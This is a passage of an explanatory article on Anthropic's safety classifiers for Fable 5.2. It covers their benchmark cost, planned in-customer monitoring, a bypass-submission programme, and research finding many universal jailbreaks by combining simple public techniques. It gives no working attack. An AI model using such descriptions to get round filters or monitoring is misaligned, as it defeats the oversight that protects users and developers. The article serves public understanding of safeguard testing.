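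The November release gives one indirect measure of how much the filters reduce performance. On a benchmark of scientific work done through a computer terminal, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% and Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model, scores 74.6%. Anthropic attributes gaps like this one to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The gap of 0.7 percentage points is small, but it doesn't measure how often the filters redirected tasks to a weaker model, which may have completed some of them. For protein design, Anthropic lists a result only for Mythos 5.2.

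Data retention was a problem for companies that don't let suppliers store their prompts. Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will automatically monitor prompts and answers while they stay in the customer's own infrastructure. This should protect privacy better than a central log, but it may make it harder for Anthropic's staff to check the requests that the filters allowed for ones they should have blocked, depending on what the monitoring sends back.

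There is little outside evidence about the later filters. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it, and it opened a programme for researchers to submit bypasses. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. This is more a warning about the industry than a measurement of Fable's classifiers, but it shows that testing public techniques only one at a time can give misleadingly good results.

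Anthropic has since argued, in a paper published on 13 November, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real conversations (reported by Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). The partner's test at Fable 5's launch, in which the model complied with no harmful request, was a single-prompt test.
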